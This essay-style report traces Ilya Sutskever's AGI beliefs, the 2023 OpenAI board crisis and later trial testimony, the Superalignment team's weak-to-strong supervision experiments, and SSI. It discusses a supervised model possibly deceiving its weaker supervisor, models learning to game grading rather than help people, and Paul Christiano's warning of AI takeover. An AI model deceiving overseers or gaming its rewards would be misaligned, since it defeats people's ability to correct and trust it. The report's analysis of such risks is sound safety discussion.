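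The law professor Tim Wu praised the book as "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *Decolonizing the Future*). After Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, Hao said in an interview, reposted as Prophecy Update's *I Saw Up Close The Dark Reality Of OpenAI’s Race* (2026), that it had been good to see much of what she had discovered laid out in evidence. The memos, emails and text messages from the trial are good reason to trust her on the company's history, but they are much less help in establishing what happened around a fire at a hotel.

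### Belief, management or a joke

Sutskever may have held something like a religious belief. The three employees who compared him to a spiritual leader and the researcher who spoke of a rapture thought he did, or at least that he acted like it. The best evidence would be that his confidence stayed the same whatever happened, or that he and his colleagues were arranging their own lives around AGI's arrival. The reports of the chant, the effigy and the bunker contain little of either. He also gave the journalist Will Douglas Heaven ordinary arguments for expecting AGI, which other researchers could dispute, though his remark that "one doesn't bet against deep learning" is closer to a creed.

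Another possibility is that Sutskever was doing a manager's job with unusual theatricality, reminding staff who spent their days on code, data and product launches what they were building and how it could go wrong. If so, the same message should also appear in serious settings, without the theatrics. It did in May 2024, when Leike resigned and wrote to his former colleagues in a public thread quoted by Fortune (2024): "Learn to feel the AGI. Act with the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing." Leike was criticising the company and asking for a change in its culture, and to him the phrase plainly meant taking the danger seriously. The chanting also seems not to have worked very well, since he thought people at OpenAI still had to learn this.

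Much of it may also have been a joke. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI chief scientist and board member Ilya Sutskever reportedly likes to burn* effigies, an anonymous commenter called the coverage clickbait. The commenter argued that if a team has people who go to Burning Man, the desert festival that ends with the burning of a giant wooden figure, then jokingly burning an effigy of the thing they are fighting is just a nod to the festival. In an office where the commenter once worked, the sales team threw a Nerf football around after each sale, and nobody took them for professional athletes. It's a good point that any workplace can look strange in print, but the commenter doesn't appear to have been at the offsite. A video or an account of people laughing would be much better evidence.

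The chant is best read as a joke, because it happened at a party and employees turned the phrase into an emoji. The effigy looks more like a management exercise, because Sutskever ordered it in advance for an audience of senior staff and, in the book's version, it came with a specific lesson about deception. The bunker could be a plan or a running joke, since people repeat both, and the published accounts mention no site or budget. The "rapture" reading has the weakest support, because it depends on one person's description of what other people believed. People also joke about things they believe, and Sutskever's colleagues may not always have known whether he was joking or serious.

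### Urging AGI on and warning about it

People around Sutskever in 2023 told Hao that he seemed to be "both boomer and doomer", more excited and more afraid than ever. Both feelings have a common source, the expectation that AGI will arrive soon and transform everything. For Sutskever, feeling the AGI was supposed to produce fear as well as excitement.

That explains his state of mind, but not why he worked at OpenAI. Nate Soares, who fears superintelligence at least as much, concluded that companies should stop trying to build it. For the same fear to lead Sutskever to OpenAI, he also had to believe that someone would build AGI anyway and that it was better for careful people to do it first. A feature in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) called it a paradox that the people who said they were most worried about AI were among the most determined to create it. According to the feature, they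 justified this by their belief that only they could keep it from endangering the world.

Critics see less of a paradox because they regard the hope and the fear as one outlook. Henry Farrell, writing in Lawfare about a book by Adam Becker, traced both to a loosely shared vision that predates ChatGPT, in which humanity either uses AI to turn stars and even galaxies into resources or becomes a resource for a runaway AI. Both outcomes assume an AI of almost unlimited power, an assumption Becker thinks is badly wrong. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* treated Altman's dismissal as a dispute among believers, in which nobody asked whether the vision was faulty. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued that the people loudest about existential risk had done as much as anyone to speed the industry up.

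AI Now's point about effects holds even if every warning was sincere. Sutskever helped build the systems he was warning about, and telling staff that they are close to the most important invention in history is a good way to make them work harder on it. But the assumption that hope and fear share could still be true. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, which makes that assumption harder to dismiss as a matter of faith, though it doesn't show that racing to build AGI was the right response.

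### How the phrase spread

By 2025 the phrase had moved into product marketing. On 20 January, Altman told people on X to cut their expectations by "100x", trying to calm rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI (Fortune, 2025). Four weeks later, on 17 February, he posted that trying the unreleased GPT-4.5 had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment for "high-taste testers" than he had expected. BGR remarked that this was how hype gets out of control again.

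Altman meant almost the opposite of what Leike meant. Leike wanted people to think about a system that did not exist yet and behave more carefully because of it. In Altman's post, the feeling is a reaction to a product that testers already had, and he doesn't call for caution. Meanwhile, journalists were using the phrase with some irony. Al-Sibai's bunker story for the news site Futurism opens under the subheading "Feel The AGI".

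In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Brockman gave this as a personal impression, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Less than four years earlier, when Sutskever led the chant in 2022, his colleagues had to imagine AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test, then compared the model with published definitions and tests. On ARC-AGI-3, which places an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps.

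## What became of the plan and of Sutskever's views

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever voting in favour, removed Altman as chief executive and said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. The next day Mollman relayed a Bloomberg report in which anonymous sources said the dispute centred on AI safety, with Sutskever and Altman disagreeing about how fast to commercialise AI products and how to limit harm to the public. This account is at best partly right, though it was easy to believe because Sutskever had spent the autumn warning about rogue superintelligence.

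### Why Sutskever voted against Altman

Before the vote, Sutskever sent a 52-page memo to the board's three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had asked him for it. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He gave this reason in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

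Sutskever confirmed the main points in court on 11 May 2026. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. He also testified that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely. Toner gave a similar account, quoted in Fortune (2026). She said there was "no one single cause" and pointed to a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight.

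"At least a year" means Sutskever's doubts began in November 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT came out and well before he made alignment his main work. He said in the deposition that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. So the timing of the vote depended more on who sat on the board than on any new alarm about AI.

One item in the memo did concern safety. Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about whether a company lawyer thought that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by OpenAI's deployment safety board. Even here, he was objecting to the alleged dishonesty rather than to a lapse in safety. When a lawyer asked him in 2025 whether the model had gone through the review, he didn't know. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved.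 He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". His reliance on unchecked accounts weakens the memo as evidence of what Altman did, but it is still good evidence of what Sutskever believed.

Sutskever's actions after the vote also fit badly with the idea of a safety coup. That weekend the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Anthropic had a reputation for putting safety first, so a director mainly trying to take AGI away from a reckless company might have welcomed the merger. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it", while the other directors were much more supportive. When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that this would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine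 extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought that weekend was definitely not one of them.

Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that by Monday Sutskever had publicly said he "deeply" regretted his part in ousting Altman. By then he was also threatening to quit unless the board resigned. In court he said he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

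Fear about superintelligence probably mattered to him in a less direct way. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. According to Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026), it opens with Sutskever doubting that Altman should have his "finger on the button" of an AI more intelligent than people. Sutskever had told Strohband in 2023 that the question of who controls the machine was the problem that would remain even if alignment were solved. Lying by a chief executive is a nuisance at an ordinary company, but it could matter to everyone if Sutskever was right about what OpenAI was building.

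By 2025, Sutskever seemed less hopeful that anyone better would take charge of AGI. He said in the deposition that the person in charge will most likely be very good at wielding power, and that choosing between such people will be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to get into that position, but worth trying.

The court record probably understates how much he thought about rogue AI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", as the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported, and witnesses mostly answer what lawyers ask. Sutskever's memo was not shaped by the lawsuit, because he wrote it earlier, in 2023. But it may also understate his concern, since a memo meant to get someone dismissed will concentrate on conduct its author can document, not on the risks of a future superintelligence.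 On balance, distrust of Altman explains most of the vote, and Sutskever's expectations about AGI made that distrust seem urgent. Fear of an AI escaping human control explains little of it.

Altman testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson, according to Fortune. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury therefore did not decide who had told the truth.

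### The weak-to-strong experiments

The Superalignment team published its main paper in December 2023, a few weeks after the board crisis. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a supervisor is much less capable than the model it supervises. Sutskever and Leike are co-authors, but not among the ten people marked as primary authors.

Nobody had a superintelligence to experiment on, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence. They trained the small model on a task using correct answers, then had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They trained the large model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

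The large model might simply copy its supervisor's labels, including the errors. The hope was that it had already learned the relevant concepts in pretraining, its initial training on a huge amount of text, so even poor labels would show it which concept to use. This is an experimental version of Sutskever's idea of "summoning" a concept a model already has.

The team measured success as the performance gap recovered:

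PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling score − weak score)

The weak score is the small model's own, the weak-to-strong score is the large model's after training on the small model's labels, and the strong ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large model gets 70% after training on the small model's labels and 80% after training on correct answers. The PGR is then (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 50%. A PGR of zero means the large model did no better than the small model, and 100% means it did as well as it would have with correct answers.

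The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. The team then also rewarded the large model during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

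The extra confidence helps because, on these tasks, the large model is usually right when it disagrees with the small one. But this change means trusting the large model over its supervisor. If the large model were confident and wrong about what people want, or had aims of its own, the same change could strengthen the views that the supervisor needed to correct. The large models in these experiments had no reason to mislead anyone, so the results don't address Mowshowitz's point about deception.

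The team used chess puzzles to test the central idea of the July announcement, that people could align one model and use it to align the next. When a very small model supervised a very large one directly, the PGR was close to zero. When the team put two intermediate-sized models between them, each training the next, the results improved a good deal. This is some evidence against Mowshowitz's comparison to a game of telephone, in which errors grow at each step. But in preliminary experiments the method helped only slightly on the language tasks, and it did not help at all on the third kind of task.

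The third task was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. It is the closest of the three to real alignment work, because RLHF depends on a model that makes this prediction. The large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work, as Leike and Sutskever had argued in July without data.

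Part of the trouble was that the large models learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was big, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR. The researchers could find that moment only by checking against correct answers, which people supervising a superintelligence would not have.

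They also named two ways their setup could be too easy. Large models may be bad at imitating small models, but a superintelligence will have read a lot about people and could be very good at predicting what a human judge would approve. The large models had also seen human-level work on these tasks in their pretraining data, while nobody has written the superhuman work a superintelligence would need to draw on.

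Later theory pointed to similar limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on the strong model's errors and traces the main limits to the quality of the weak supervisor and to overtraining on its labels. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model outperforms its weak supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Disagreement can therefore be a good sign, but only when those assumptions hold, which is hard to check for someone who can't judge the answers.

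### Did OpenAI deliver the compute?

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". Four days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. His sources were six people familiar with the team's work.

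They said OpenAI reset each team's compute budget every quarter, and Superalignment's share was far below the pledge. Researchers could ask for extra processors between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. By their account, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. On an even schedule, the team would have been due only about 4% of the July 2023 compute after ten months, so a total far below 20% would not yet have broken the promise. As Leike had said in 2023, the compute was also pledged to the problem rather than to the team, so OpenAI could have argued that other groups were using part of it. OpenAI did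 not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The repeated refusals are harder to explain away, because a company that intends to spend a fifth of its existing compute on a problem does not normally turn down small requests from the main team working on it. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented how the team ended. But they risked their jobs or valuable shares by talking, and Leike had already made the central complaint under his own name.

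Five of them said the team's access to compute got worse after the fight over Altman, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problem had been there from the start. If that person is right, OpenAI was already underfunding the work while Sutskever was its chief scientist and a director, so his later loss of influence can't explain the failure.

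Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X that they were grateful for his work and that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work to match each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of the models under development over theoretical work on much more powerful ones. They do not mention compute in the parts of their reply that Kahn quotes.

By then the team no longer existed. Sutskever had not returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Kahn's sources said he had no part in directing the team, despite reports that he was leading it remotely. He announced his departure on 14 May 2024 in a friendly statement, quoted by Fortune (2024), in which he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". Leike left within days, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

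Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another OpenAI safety team, gave a later date at the trial. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported her testimony that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would disband both Superalignment and her own team. Kahn's date is more reliable, since he was writing the week after the closure, but Campbell's testimony suggests that the closure was part of a wider retreat from safety work. She said OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without the kind of work these teams did.

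### Safe Superintelligence

In June 2024 Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They wrote that safe superintelligence was "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map", as quoted in Fortune (2024). Investors had put in more than $3 billion by late 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, according to CTech. In his deposition Sutskever said only that he had left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision", and that SSI existed to do a new and different kind of research.

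SSI had originally planned to build superintelligence without releasing products along the way, which would spare it the pressure of a commercial race. In November 2025, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw the attraction of this plan but now gave more weight to releasing AI gradually, because people find it so hard to imagine very powerful AI that they need to see it. This brought him somewhat closer to the position that Altman and Brockman had taken against Leike, that safety work should draw on experience with real systems.

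His picture of superintelligence had also changed. In 2023 he had talked about systems that would see things people can't, but he now described something more like a brilliant, eager teenager. It would not know how to do every job at release but could learn any of them. That makes safety harder in one respect, because much of what such a system becomes would depend on what it learns after its developers finish testing it.

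He had also become less confident in simply making models bigger. He told Patel that the field was returning to an age of research, and that existing models' main weakness was that they generalized far worse than people. He connected this to alignment, suggesting that models' fragile grasp of human values might be another case of unreliable generalization. On that view, his new company's research continues the interest in alignment he had at OpenAI.

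Sutskever had wanted AI to feel parental care for humans, but he later wanted it to care for all sentient life. He thought this might be easier to achieve than care for humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient and might understand others by modelling them on itself, as people seem to do when they feel for animals. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so an AI with this aim might give humans very little weight. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion and said that some cap on the power of the strongest systems would help.

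This is a serious objection. The baby analogy was reassuring because a parent puts the baby first. An AI that cared impartially about every sentient being would not put people first, so they would be safe only as long as their interests did not conflict with those of a much larger population.

Sutskever still predicted that AI companies would become more cautious and cooperate on safety as AI came to feel more powerful. He also returned to merging with machines as a way for people to keep a role in the long run, but this time he said he didn't like the solution.

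### The deadline and the forecast in late 2026

Leike and Sutskever's deadline is July 2027. As of December 2026, the team responsible for meeting it has been gone for two and a half years. Leike had hoped to have the automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI's internal goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. That system would do AI research in general, so it could speed up capabilities at least as much as alignment, as Mowshowitz had warned.

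The July 2023 announcement had also defined success as convincing the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved. In June 2026, Irving thought compelling evidence was missing for the step beyond human level, which suggests that those communities had not been convinced. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, was much more worried. Forbes Australia reported that in November 2026 he told a Toronto audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Leike had warned of the same problem in 2023.

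The forecast that superintelligence could arrive "this decade" is still unresolved. Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI was already here, but AGI is a lower threshold than superintelligence. Sutskever gave a later forecast when he spoke to Patel. He expected a system that could learn like a person, and then become superhuman, in five to twenty years, which means between late 2030 and 2045. He also expected existing methods to stall before producing such a system, but ten months later GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests something close to the ability he had said models lacked. If Christiano is right about the next three years, an AI capable of taking over could exist by the end of 2029, before the earliest date in Sutskever's range.
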